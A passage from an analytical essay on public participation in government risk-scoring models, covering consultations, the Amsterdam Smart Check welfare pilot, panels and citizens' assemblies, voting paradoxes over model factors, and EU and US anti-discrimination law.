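How each government sought comments helps to explain who responded. The US notice contained nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The final plan came out six days after the deadline, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told the researchers that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and used them, but six days is very little time to do that, even with 73 responses.

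Australia also held roundtables and an online meeting for 345 people. The official report on Robodebt, a scheme that had used automation to claim unlawful debts from welfare recipients, came out during the consultation and may have made people more willing to respond. The government then published a response that linked concerns to planned measures, including a temporary group of expert advisers.

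Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems right for Colombia and the United States. The US report mentioned that the agency had sought comments but did not show how they had affected it. The verdict on Australia is hard to reconcile with their own account, in which the government explained what it had heard and what it would do, and replied to points from particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. Even if its measures were inadequate, the Australian government met a duty to answer its critics that the other two did not meet.

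They also criticise all three governments because far less than 1% of the population took part. This is the wrong standard because in the United States, 1% would mean more than three million comments, and no agency could answer them individually. The number of comments matters less than whether they include views from the people the policy will affect and the arguments that could change it. Colombia did badly by that standard too, with three responses from civil society organisations and one from a private individual.

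### Feeling heard

Many people doubt that commenting achieves anything. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, in which an average of 32% of respondents thought it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

Yan and colleagues tested whether reading other people's comments would change such attitudes. They built a tool that searches recordings of council meetings in Ann Arbor and Seattle, shows what residents said on a subject, and uses a language model to summarise their comments, with a link from each claim to the original speech. They surveyed 72 residents, let them explore the tool, and surveyed them again at least two days later. Most spent only a few minutes actively using the tool.

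| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| My voice is heard in local government decisions | 28% | 46% |
| Public commenters advocate for issues I care about | 49% | 62% |
| Public commenters can influence the council | 49% | 51% |

Participants also learned something about procedure. The share who knew what their city allows people to talk about rose from 53% to 74%.

The rise from 28% to 46% is striking because nothing about either council had changed. Nobody had spoken at a meeting, and the tool did not show how councillors voted or whether they had taken any notice. Seeing other residents raise concerns like their own apparently made participants feel better represented. Their belief that commenters can influence the council barely changed, which was sensible, since they had learned nothing new about that influence.

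The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Of the participants, 78% were White, 72% had a degree and 64% had lived in their city for more than ten years, so they resembled the people who already take part in politics. People who have had a bad experience with a benefits office might react differently to a page of other people's complaints.

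The result is a warning for agencies, like the experiments with slight control over forecasts. An agency could raise the share of residents who feel heard by installing a good search tool, without ever changing a factor in the model. Fourteen of the 72 participants asked for the missing information about the council's decisions and their outcomes. One wrote, "I want to know if public opinion shaped decisions." An agency that answers each argument in its reasons provides this information.

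Pandey and Saxena argue that asking people to testify again and again without a real response wears away their ability to act politically, and that this harm is separate from any the system does. After years of campaigning in Detroit, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". One activist's remark cannot establish such a general claim, and campaigners who do get answers are often exhausted too. But the possible harm is a good reason not to hold a hearing when the decision has already been made.

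### Mass and machine-written comments

Online comment systems are easy to flood. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One student had submitted millions of them under made-up names. Language models make such campaigns harder to detect because they can word every comment differently.

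Flooding a consultation with comments would ruin it if the agency counted them as votes. It does less damage if the agency has a duty to answer comments, since ten thousand copies of an argument need only one reply, and a good argument deserves a reply even if a machine wrote it. But among the copies, officials may still miss the comment from the resident who knows about the biased inspection records. An agency will be tempted to have a language model sort the comments into themes, and if the agency fixes the themes beforehand, it may lose the same objections that Allegheny County's documents left out. *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (Shen, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020) suggests asking people with competing interests to discuss a disputed model and write a proposal together. The paper does not test the idea, but a group that meets to argue over a draft is much harder to fake than written comments.

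## Who speaks for the people affected, and with what authority

If a group is to argue over a model and write a proposal, somebody has to decide who its members are and what happens when the agency disagrees with them. The 1,000 claimants in the invented city are the obvious people to ask, but their interests differ. Removing migration background from the model spares 100 of them an inspection and means that 100 others are inspected instead.

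### Who counts as affected

A person is affected by a choice about a model if the agency may treat her differently depending on what it chooses. This includes everyone the model scores, whether or not an inspector visits. Some of the 29 claimants whose errors the city misses will have a larger debt to repay when the errors are found. People whose treatment depends on somebody else's score are also affected. A correct score may protect a child from a violent parent, while a false alarm puts another family through an investigation. The child and the wrongly suspected parent would want different thresholds.

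Taxpayers have an interest in the model because they pay for its errors, but the model does not change how the city treats them, and the elected council already looks after public money. Future claimants are harder to represent, since nobody knows who will lose a job next year. Current claimants can speak for them on most questions, but might accept stricter checks on new applications in return for fewer checks on themselves.

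Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, accepts that nobody can draw a precise boundary around the people affected and that it will move. For AI in the care of older people, he would include representatives of older people, staff, carers at home, care-home managers and perhaps the software's suppliers. He adds that excluded groups should be able to contest the decision, which is a useful safeguard. Including suppliers seems a mistake, because a panel can question them as witnesses without giving them a vote on their own products.

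### Choosing the speakers

The easiest way to recruit participants is to let anyone take part. This mostly attracts people who have free time and trust officials, and claimants who are afraid of the benefits office will stay away.

Drawing names by lot avoids this problem, but the result depends on whose names are in the draw. If the city draws a panel of 20 from all of its 100,000 residents, for example, there is about an 82% chance that the panel contains no claimants. If it draws only from claimants, it can expect two people from each of the two groups of 100 that would swap places if migration background were removed, but each group still has a 12% chance of having nobody on the panel. The city could reserve five seats for each of the four groups in the example. The two small groups would then hold half the seats with a fifth of the claimants, and somebody would have to decide whether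 that is fair.

Agencies can also appoint people they consider suitable, as researchers usually do. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) covers 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and interviews with 12 of the researchers behind them. In 74 of the 80 projects, the project leaders chose the participants. Some used stand-ins, with teachers representing children and actors representing patients. One interviewee had recruited colleagues at a technology company because they shared a background with the intended users. Stand-ins are cheap and easy to reach, but they will not be investigated if the model is wrong. Neither will the academic experts who make up Rotterdam's advisory council on algorithms, the Algoritmeadviesraad, although they are probably much better than most claimants at finding technical faults.

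Advocacy groups know many cases and can keep up a campaign for years. They can speak for people who cannot take part themselves, such as young children, though Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that these groups bring their own agendas. The cases they see are also a biased sample, because a claimant whom an inspector treated badly may call an advocate, while one whose underpayment an inspector corrected has no reason to.

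For a benefits model, the best compromise is probably to draw most of the panel by lot from the claimants, reserve a few seats for small groups that the decision would affect most, and have advocacy groups give evidence. The city would need to work out who would gain and lose from each option before reserving those seats.

### From advice to veto

Sherry Arnstein, an American expert on citizen participation, published the best-known scale of authority in 1969. Her "ladder" has eight rungs. She did not count the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as participation. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because officials keep the right to decide. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

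Four levels are enough for most decisions about a model. The table shows what each would require if a panel in the invented city objected to the use of migration background.

| Authority | What the city must do to keep the factor | Nearest rung on Arnstein's ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Listen to the objection | Consultation |
| Duty to answer | Publish its reasons for rejecting the objection | Consultation, with a record |
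| Joint decision | Win enough of the panel's votes | Partnership |
| Veto | Persuade the panel to withdraw the objection | Delegated power |

More formal authority does not always give people more of what they want. A panel with a veto can stop the city from using a factor, but cannot make it look for underpayments. When a joint board decides by vote, three claimants among nine members can lose every time.

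Few projects get beyond the lower levels of participation. Delgado and colleagues rated the 80 projects separately on their goals, the choices open to participants, who took part and how, so they give no single count of projects that went beyond consultation. All 80 let people influence the user interface, such as how the system explains its results. Only eight involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose. In a separate count, eight projects accepted input on the type of model, its factors, its objective or its thresholds. This is the 10% that Simson and colleagues cite. Even in those projects, participants did not necessarily make the decisions. Of the 80, only 18 met the same participants more than once, and three involved members of the community from beginning to end.

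None of the 80 projects let participants reject AI altogether. This is partly because the researchers searched for papers about designing AI systems, and a project that participants had stopped at the first meeting would seldom produce one. The search also concentrated on computing conferences, so it may have missed work by governments and charities. But the interviews suggest that the pattern is real. Researchers described employers and agencies that would discuss how to use AI, but not whether to use it. One admitted that when he called work "participatory", he often meant that someone had given two hours of their time.

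More recent evidence from government is similar, though it comes from a small study. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, interviewed 11 people who worked on public-sector algorithms in the Netherlands, ten of them in social security. Citizens were missing at every stage, from design to use. The study asked mainly about communication inside the projects, so interviewees had less reason to mention outsiders. They also described developers who made policy decisions because nobody gave them guidance.

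### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen applications for welfare benefits. The city consulted the people the model would affect, and they asked the city to stop. The main account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports published its statistical tests in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

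Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. A national system had helped to wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In Amsterdam, caseworkers read every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped that a model would send fewer people to the investigators and find errors in a larger share of their cases. The city predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

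Smart Check used 15 factors, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses an applicant had on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the developers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each factor adds to a score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one official would check each flagged application, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit. Staff were to receive training and instructions against trusting the model too much. The city also assessed the risks to privacy and human rights, and its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

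The training records came from about 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn to repeat the investigators' mistakes. The city also admitted that the label "worth investigating" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

The city also had to decide what equal treatment meant. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the first version of the model.

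| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model put Dutch applicants at a disadvantage by the last measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

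### The recipients' objection

The Participation Council advised the city on welfare policy. It existed under an ordinance, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van de Verordening op de Participatieraad* (2015), and its 15 members included benefit recipients and advocates. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021 and met with it twice more. In response to its comments, staff cut the number of factors and excluded some that might cause bias, including age. Most of the projects in the review by Delgado and colleagues allowed participants less influence than this.

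But the council opposed the whole project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring all of them was disproportionate. The city could reply that caseworkers already screened every application, and that the model looked for serious errors as well as fraud. Both replies are partly persuasive, but neither settles whether a statistical profile is more intrusive than a caseworker's reading. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. The members had also experienced that system as people subject to its mistakes.

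The city continued, and in May 2022 it tested the model on recent applications without consequences for the applicants. By the measure the city had chosen, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

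The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others, and they did the reverse among cases not worth investigating. The gap between nationalities nearly disappeared, but the gap between parents and people without children grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the change could still disadvantage people with particular combinations of traits, such as women with a migration background. In internal tests, the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a pilot.

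### The pilot and the decision to stop

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. It covered nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased instead of decreasing, and the share that found a problem was about the same as under the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which is plausible because problem cases were so common in the training records. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations but might not have fixed the reversed bias.

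The comparison with caseworkers is less certain than it sounds. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person was to review each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the old screening, so the city could not compare the two during the pilot. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison uses earlier figures, and the applicants may have changed since then. Privacy law also prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports had to rely on the city's own totals.

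De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the project. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify a model whose pilot showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

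The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, explains the end of the project differently from Groot Wassink. It describes the pilot's results as positive on the chosen measures and attributes the decision to concerns in the city council that matched those of the Participation Council. This account is hard to reconcile with the figures the city gave the journalists. Groot Wassink's explanation deserves more weight, because he made the decision and had to defend it to the councillors.

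After receiving the recipients' objection, the city rebuilt the model and used it on real applicants, and it stopped only 20 months later, so the objection did not decide the matter. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have continued. The poor results were not enough on their own, since the project team saw them as a reason for more work. They became a reason to stop because an elected council could hold the official accountable for continuing. The Participation Council may have contributed by making councillors familiar with the risk of discrimination, though nobody has shown that it did.

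Councillors also joined the debate late. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, complained that the city had told them about Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of development and a year after the recipients had asked the city to stop. The public record is still incomplete. The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as "out of use" but leaves out the pilot's results and still describes the model as fairer and more effective than staff.

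### A right to refuse

With a veto in March 2022, the Participation Council could have spared applicants the pilot and saved some of the money, but this does not prove that it should have had one. The council was right to distrust this model, but it could also have vetoed a model that reduced needless investigations, and the people investigated as a result would have been affected too.

The value of refusing a model also depends on what replaces it. In the invented city, returning to random inspections would treat people with and without a migration background equally, but would find about a third fewer wrong claims. In Amsterdam, the alternative was a screening process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping the model was a decision to return to that process. Anke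 van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and said the council had always maintained this.

Berkers is right about the existing process, but his point supports fixing both that process and the model more than it supports keeping the model. A person or group that refuses a model should be able to require the agency to test the existing process by the same measures. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers and then postponed it several times.

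A right to refuse is therefore most defensible if it sends the decision to elected politicians instead of ending the project. If a panel of affected people rejected a model, the agency would have to suspend work, answer the objection in public, and win a council vote before resuming. In Amsterdam, such a rule would have brought Smart Check before the councillors a year earlier, before any applicant faced an investigation because of it. The councillors might still have overruled the recipients, but they would have had to do so openly, and voters could have held them responsible.

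A council vote would not protect a group that the elected majority is willing to harm. For uses that threaten basic rights, a legal ban or a court is a better safeguard than a panel or a council vote. For ordinary models, giving a small unelected panel the last word would repeat the problem lay control is meant to solve, because other affected people would have no say over the panel.

When people can exercise a right matters as much as the form the right takes. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) advises US states to ask whether to use AI at all before they discuss how. After years of work, an agency has committed staff and a budget to the project, and it starts to see every bad result as a reason to build another version.

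### A separate power of control

Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes institutions that would first consider whether to use AI at all. His "weak democratic control" covers only the government's own systems. The government must disclose them, it may use them only under laws that voters can influence through elections, and an authority independent of the executive must supervise it. He would require specific legal permission for a predictive model because an agency makes policy when it buys one, unlike when it buys a word processor.

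The idea for the independent authority comes from Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, who wanted a "control" branch of government alongside the legislature, executive and courts. Taiwan partly adopted the idea in its Control Yuan, which can audit agencies and censure officials. Bogiatzis-Gibbons imagines a body that can order an agency to change, restrict or stop using an AI system. Countries unwilling to rewrite their constitutions could instead create an oversight agency whose board the legislature appoints and can remove only for good cause.

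Under this scheme, Amsterdam's councillors would have had to authorise Smart Check before it screened anyone, and the recipients could have taken their objection to a body able to act on it. That body might still have disagreed with them. The city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission both reviewed and approved Smart Check, and a supervisor staffed by lawyers and data scientists could easily do the same. Independence from the executive therefore does not by itself give affected people any influence. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests that the board might include representatives of different groups, but this brings back the problem of choosing them.

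### Citizens' assemblies

Strong democratic control, in his terms, extends to private systems and gives a direct role to the people a system affects. It relies mainly on citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and reach a common position. A national assembly would decide what anyone may use AI for, and other assemblies would make rules for fields such as policing or children's social care. Their rules would be binding, because he thinks participation without power can become a cynical way to dispose of complaints.

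The assemblies would decide which values a system should serve, examine experts' claims about its effects, and set limits on its use. They would not choose training records or measures of accuracy. In Amsterdam, an assembly on welfare could have decided whether the city may profile applicants at all. IJmker thought this was the political question the city had never properly discussed.

But an assembly for a whole field would meet too rarely to examine every model in it, and Smart Check's problems appeared only in use. If an assembly had approved profiling on condition that it was fair, officials would still have chosen which of the four measures of fairness to use. Bogiatzis-Gibbons also leaves open how to choose the members of these field assemblies and how they should vote. He notes that drawing names by lot may include more kinds of people, while chosen representatives may express a group's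 views better. Until somebody settles these rules, nobody can tell whether claimants would have real power or only a few seats among people who have never applied for a benefit.

Existing assemblies usually have less authority than he proposes. The European Commission's citizens' panels, as openresearch.amsterdam describes them, make recommendations that the Commission can decline. Giving such a body binding power would make its membership much more controversial, because people who lost out from a decision would ask why 100 people chosen by lot should overrule their elected representatives.

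### Representatives inside the agency

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) makes a more modest proposal for the US federal government. It is based on a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) programme that recruits and trains patients to help oversee medicines. Patients won this role after campaigning during the AIDS epidemic, and they now help decide how companies design trials, what counts as success, and which risks are worth taking.

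Under the plan, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, would try out "decision subject representatives" when agencies buy AI for decisions about matters such as housing or jobs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would involve these representatives in writing technical standards. Congress could also include the programme in new laws.

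Purchasing is a good moment to involve representatives of the people affected, because the agency has not yet committed itself. They could insist that the supplier measure the errors that matter to claimants, as patients have pressed companies to measure the symptoms that matter to them. They would also serve long enough to learn the subject, unlike people who attend a single workshop. But many of the models with the most serious consequences belong to states and counties, where a federal purchasing pilot would have no direct effect.

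The comparison with medicine also has limits. A patient and the FDA both want a drug that works, whereas a claimant may want fewer inspections and the benefits office more. An agency that picks the representatives of people it investigates will be tempted to pick agreeable ones. And a representative who can only advise will have no more power than Amsterdam's Participation Council had. The Federation of American Scientists recognises the danger of participation for show. A simple improvement would be to let representatives delay a purchase until the head of the agency answers their objection in writing.

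### Pay, technical help and capture

Any of these bodies can fail if its members have too little time or depend on the agency for information. Amsterdam paid the members of its Participation Council a monthly allowance, but Oakland's volunteer commissioners did not get one. Agencies could afford to do more. A tenth of what Amsterdam spent on Smart Check would have paid all 15 members €30 an hour for about 59 hours each and left nearly €27,000 to hire their own analyst. The city would also need to ensure that the payments did not reduce members' benefits.

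An analyst who works for the panel is more useful to it than general training in AI. The Participation Council could see that the project was risky, but it would have needed technical help to ask for the model's results by nationality and family status, or to notice that problem cases were far too common in the training records. Researchers told Delgado and colleagues that user-research specialists often act as go-betweens because participants cannot judge the effects of design choices on their own. These specialists decide whom to invite and what to pass on, so they can amplify some people's views and lose others. If they work for the agency, the panel cannot check what they left out. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests a secretariat drawn from several disciplines, and experts who question each other in front of the panel's members.

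Members' views may also change as they learn. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that participants in a project to share out resources began by favouring their own neighbourhood and ended by caring more about poverty elsewhere. Discussion may be meant to produce such changes. But a claimant who spends years in meetings with officials may also come to see complaints as the officials do, and an observer could not easily tell one kind of change from the other. Limited terms reduce this risk, but they also remove people just as they have learned how the system works.

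The agency's power over the body itself is harder to limit. In January 2024, two months after Smart Check ended, Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council. The decision, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the dispute caused the abolition. In the meantime, the city would consult organisations that represent recipients, with no ordinance to regulate how.

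Rules for the Participation Council's successor (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) limit members to two three-year terms, bar former members of the old council, and aim to divide the seats equally between recipients and their organisations. A later text (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) opens membership to former recipients and to people who know the system through professional or voluntary work. Barring former members may bring in people the old council missed, but it also excludes those who remember how the city handled the last objection. An elected council has to be able to reform a body that does not work, but it could avoid leaving a gap by keeping the old body in place until the new one has met.

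## Decisions that a public vote on a model cannot settle

Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise the city. Suppose the invented city instead lets claimants vote on the model, shows them the effects on every group beforehand, and promises to do whatever the majority chooses. The votes could still combine into a model that most claimants dislike or that the law forbids. Publishing the model could lead people to change what they write on their forms. If the city replaces its formula with a language model that reads case files, claimants will have no list of factors to vote on.

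### Separate votes that add up badly

The claimants might split into three equal blocs. The first would object to the model using migration background but accept its use of the district, and the second would take the opposite view. Both of these blocs would want the city to find more errors than random inspections would. The third would want neither factor in the model.

| Ranking | First bloc | Second bloc | Third bloc |
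|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Remove M only | Remove N only | Remove both |
| Second | Keep both | Keep both | Remove M only |
| Third | Remove N only | Remove M only | Remove N only |
| Worst | Remove both | Remove both | Keep both |

If the city holds a separate vote on each factor, the first and third blocs vote to remove M, and the second and third vote to remove N. This removes both factors, so the city has to inspect people at random. Two of the three blocs consider this the worst possible result.

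*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, 1998) describes a more extreme case, in which the winning combination received the fewest votes. This can happen only when there are at least three questions. Suppose the city's model also uses late declarations, and each bloc wants to keep a different factor and drop the other two. Every factor then loses by two to one, leaving a model with no factors, which nobody voted for.

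The two-factor example is closer to a problem that Lacy and Niou (2000) analyse in *A Problem with Referendums*. Separate majority votes can select an option that would lose to every alternative, because some people's answer to one question depends on the answer to another. Such views are reasonable when factors overlap. If the city removes M and refits the model, the weight on the district rises from 4 points to 10, so a claimant might accept the district alongside M but object to it alone. She cannot express this on a ballot that asks about each factor separately. Xia, Lang and Ying point out in *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes* that voters like her may not know how to answer, since they have to guess how the other vote will go.

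Separate votes can also disappoint a majority when no voter's answer on one factor depends on their answers on the others. Suppose two of five equal groups want to remove all three factors, while each of the other three groups wants to remove only one, a different one in each case. Each removal passes by three groups to two. But the last three groups have each lost on two of the three questions, so if they care equally about each factor, they would rather have kept all three. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) defines Anscombe's paradox as a majority preferring the exact opposite of what the separate votes produced.

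Similar patterns occur in real votes. In November 1990, Californians voted on 28 propositions. Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County and found that nobody had voted for the combination that won there. There are 268 million possible combinations of answers to 28 questions, so this is less surprising than it sounds. The results for three propositions on borrowing for environmental projects are more informative. The county approved two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6% of voters had chosen, while 26% had voted for all three and 25% for none. The ballots do not record how many people disliked this result.

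The obvious remedy is to vote on whole models. The city could use the Borda count, as the food charity in Pittsburgh did, and give each model three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Removing only M would win with six points, ahead of removing only N (five) and keeping both (four). Removing both, which won the separate votes, would come last with three. A small change in the rankings could still alter the result. If the third bloc swapped its second and third choices, removing only N would win instead.

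Ranking whole models soon becomes impractical as factors are added. Brams and colleagues think that more than about eight combinations would burden voters. Three factors, each either kept or removed, already give eight combinations, and ten give 1,024. If people name only their favourite, their votes scatter, and in the example the result is a three-way tie. A computer could combine conditional answers, such as "remove the district only if migration background stays", but *On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule* (2024) shows that one natural way of doing so becomes prohibitively hard to compute, even in restricted cases.

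The city could instead vote on one factor at a time and announce each result before the next vote. If claimants first remove M, the first and second blocs will then vote to keep N to avoid an empty model. If they start with N, they will keep M. Lacy and Niou show that voting in sequence avoids an outcome that would lose to every other, but here whoever sets the order also chooses the winner. Xia and colleagues show that with more questions, the result can still be very unpopular.

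A public agency would probably do best to offer voters a short list of complete models, with the expected inspections and errors beside each one. Whoever writes the list has much of the power, so claimants should be able to add their own model before the vote.

### Factors that a majority may not choose

A better ballot does not protect a group too small to win the vote. In the health insurance study, some participants chose to use only White people's data. A majority can also burden a minority deliberately, and Danish housing policy shows how a single criterion can do this without machine learning.

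A 2018 Danish law applies to public housing areas with at least 1,000 residents and problems such as unemployment or crime. If immigrants from "non-Western" countries and their descendants have made up more than half of an area's residents for five years, the area must reduce its share of public family housing to 40% by 2030. Landlords have ended leases, and owners have sold or demolished homes. In CBS News' *Top Denmark court upholds law allowing eviction of "non-Western" residents from "ghettos"*, the chief legal officer of the national tenants' organisation says the law is unpopular with public tenants but popular with the population at large. A former member of parliament defends it by saying that incomes and employment in these areas have risen.

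European Union law puts some of these choices beyond a vote. The Race Equality Directive forbids direct discrimination, which means treating people less favourably because of their ethnic origin. It also restricts indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. A government can justify such a rule only by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary, so public support alone does not justify it.

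The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025) explains how these tests apply to the Danish law. Nationality or country of birth alone does not establish someone's ethnic origin. But a criterion that covers several ethnic origins may still be inseparably linked to ethnicity, and judges may look for evidence of this in the law's preparatory documents. The court left the decision to the Danish courts. The case then returned to Denmark's Eastern High Court, according to The Brussels Times' *European court rules that forced integration of migrants in Denmark* (2025).

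In November 2026, Denmark's Supreme Court ruled on a different estate, in Helsingør, and found no ethnic discrimination. According to Kommersant's *Дания снижает концентрацию пришлого населения*, the court reasoned that the criterion divides people into two groups that each contain many ethnic origins, and that people of the same origin may belong to either. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the European court's warning about criteria that cover several origins. A European city that used migration background in a risk score therefore could not be sure whether a judge would treat that background as ethnicity.

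If a judge found that using the factor was direct discrimination, a majority vote could not make it lawful. Otherwise, the city would probably still have to defend its model against a claim of indirect discrimination. It would need to explain why finding 91 wrong claims instead of 60 justifies sending every inspector to people with a migration background, and why clearer forms or better income data would not work instead. Removing M would not resolve the problem, because people with a migration background would still make up 80% of those inspected.

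Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the use of data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health and certain other sensitive facts, unless an exception applies. A vote by claimants is not an exception. The prohibition can also make discrimination harder to detect, since an agency that does not know people's ethnicity cannot compare error rates between ethnic groups.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI has eased this problem. According to DLA Piper, a new Article 4a of the AI Act permits using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Freshfields notes that the permission used to cover only providers of high-risk systems and now extends to providers and deployers of all AI systems. EDRi counts the change among those that weaken or complicate existing safeguards.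 The permission helps a panel mainly because an agency can no longer so easily cite privacy as a reason not to check for bias, but it does not allow a majority to add ethnicity to a score.

The United States has moved in the other direction on unintended discrimination. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. For decades, the Justice Department's regulations also banned neutral criteria with discriminatory effects. The department repealed that ban with effect from 10 December 2025 in *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025). It argued that Congress had prohibited only intentional discrimination and that the ban pushed agencies to balance results by race.

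The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) made the same change in June, and the U.S. Department of Education (2026) followed in July. The health department, HHS (2026), which is funding the new child protection models, announced its own rule on 23 July. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the department did not invite comment beforehand, and the rule took effect immediately.

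These repeals matter for models like New York's child protection score, which leaves out race but includes geography and past calls. A 2001 Supreme Court ruling barred private citizens from suing under the regulations on discriminatory effects, which left enforcement to federal departments. The Justice Department has now promised not to pursue such cases against the bodies it funds. A family suing under Title VI would have to show that the agency meant to discriminate. State laws and some other federal statutes may still cover unintended effects, but federal protection against proxies for race is much weaker than it was.

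### When the law blocks a correction

An informed majority might want to use a protected factor to help a minority. Suppose a panel in the invented city votes for equal numbers of inspections among people with and without a migration background. The city could inspect the 250 highest-risk claimants from each group, and would find about 64 wrong claims. But it would have to record everyone's background and use it to sort claimants into separate lists.

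A U.S. court that saw this as classification by national origin would apply strict scrutiny, so the city would have to prove that it had a compelling reason and that its method went no further than necessary. It would probably lose, because choosing everyone at random also treats the groups equally on average and finds almost as many errors (60). The Justice Department removed a clause that allowed, and sometimes required, recipients of federal money to use race to overcome discriminatory effects. It objected that the clause did not mention strict scrutiny, and cited the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard's use of race in admissions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Commerce Title VI Regulations* also removed that department's provisions on affirmative action.

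The obstacle is more serious when no neutral method works nearly as well, for example when a model must use race to correct for bias in arrest records. A panel might come to support this use of race, but its vote would not make the practice lawful. The extra waiting time credited to Black kidney patients is probably easier to defend, since it corrected a known error in individual records.

EU law is somewhat more permissive. The Race Equality Directive allows countries to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. But the Court of Justice has rejected automatic preferences for women in employment, so an agency could not assume that every correction a panel approved would be legal.

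The law also leaves many minorities without protection from a majority vote. Neither the directive nor Title VI mentions poverty, so unless national law adds protection, a majority may keep a factor that singles out the poorest claimants, as long as the factor does not also discriminate by ethnicity.

### What people can fake

Claimants cannot vote sensibly on a model that the agency keeps secret. Agencies often object that if they publish factors and weights, people will learn how to escape inspection. The danger depends on what someone would have to do to change each factor.

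Claimants cannot change their age or country of birth. They can leave district N, but few would move house to avoid an inspection, and giving a relative's address is much easier. An agency can check earnings against employers' records, as Cnaf does when it pre-fills income declarations, but will find it harder to check whether an adult son still lives at home. Some changes are welcome, as when publishing the 6 points added for a late declaration may persuade people to declare on time.

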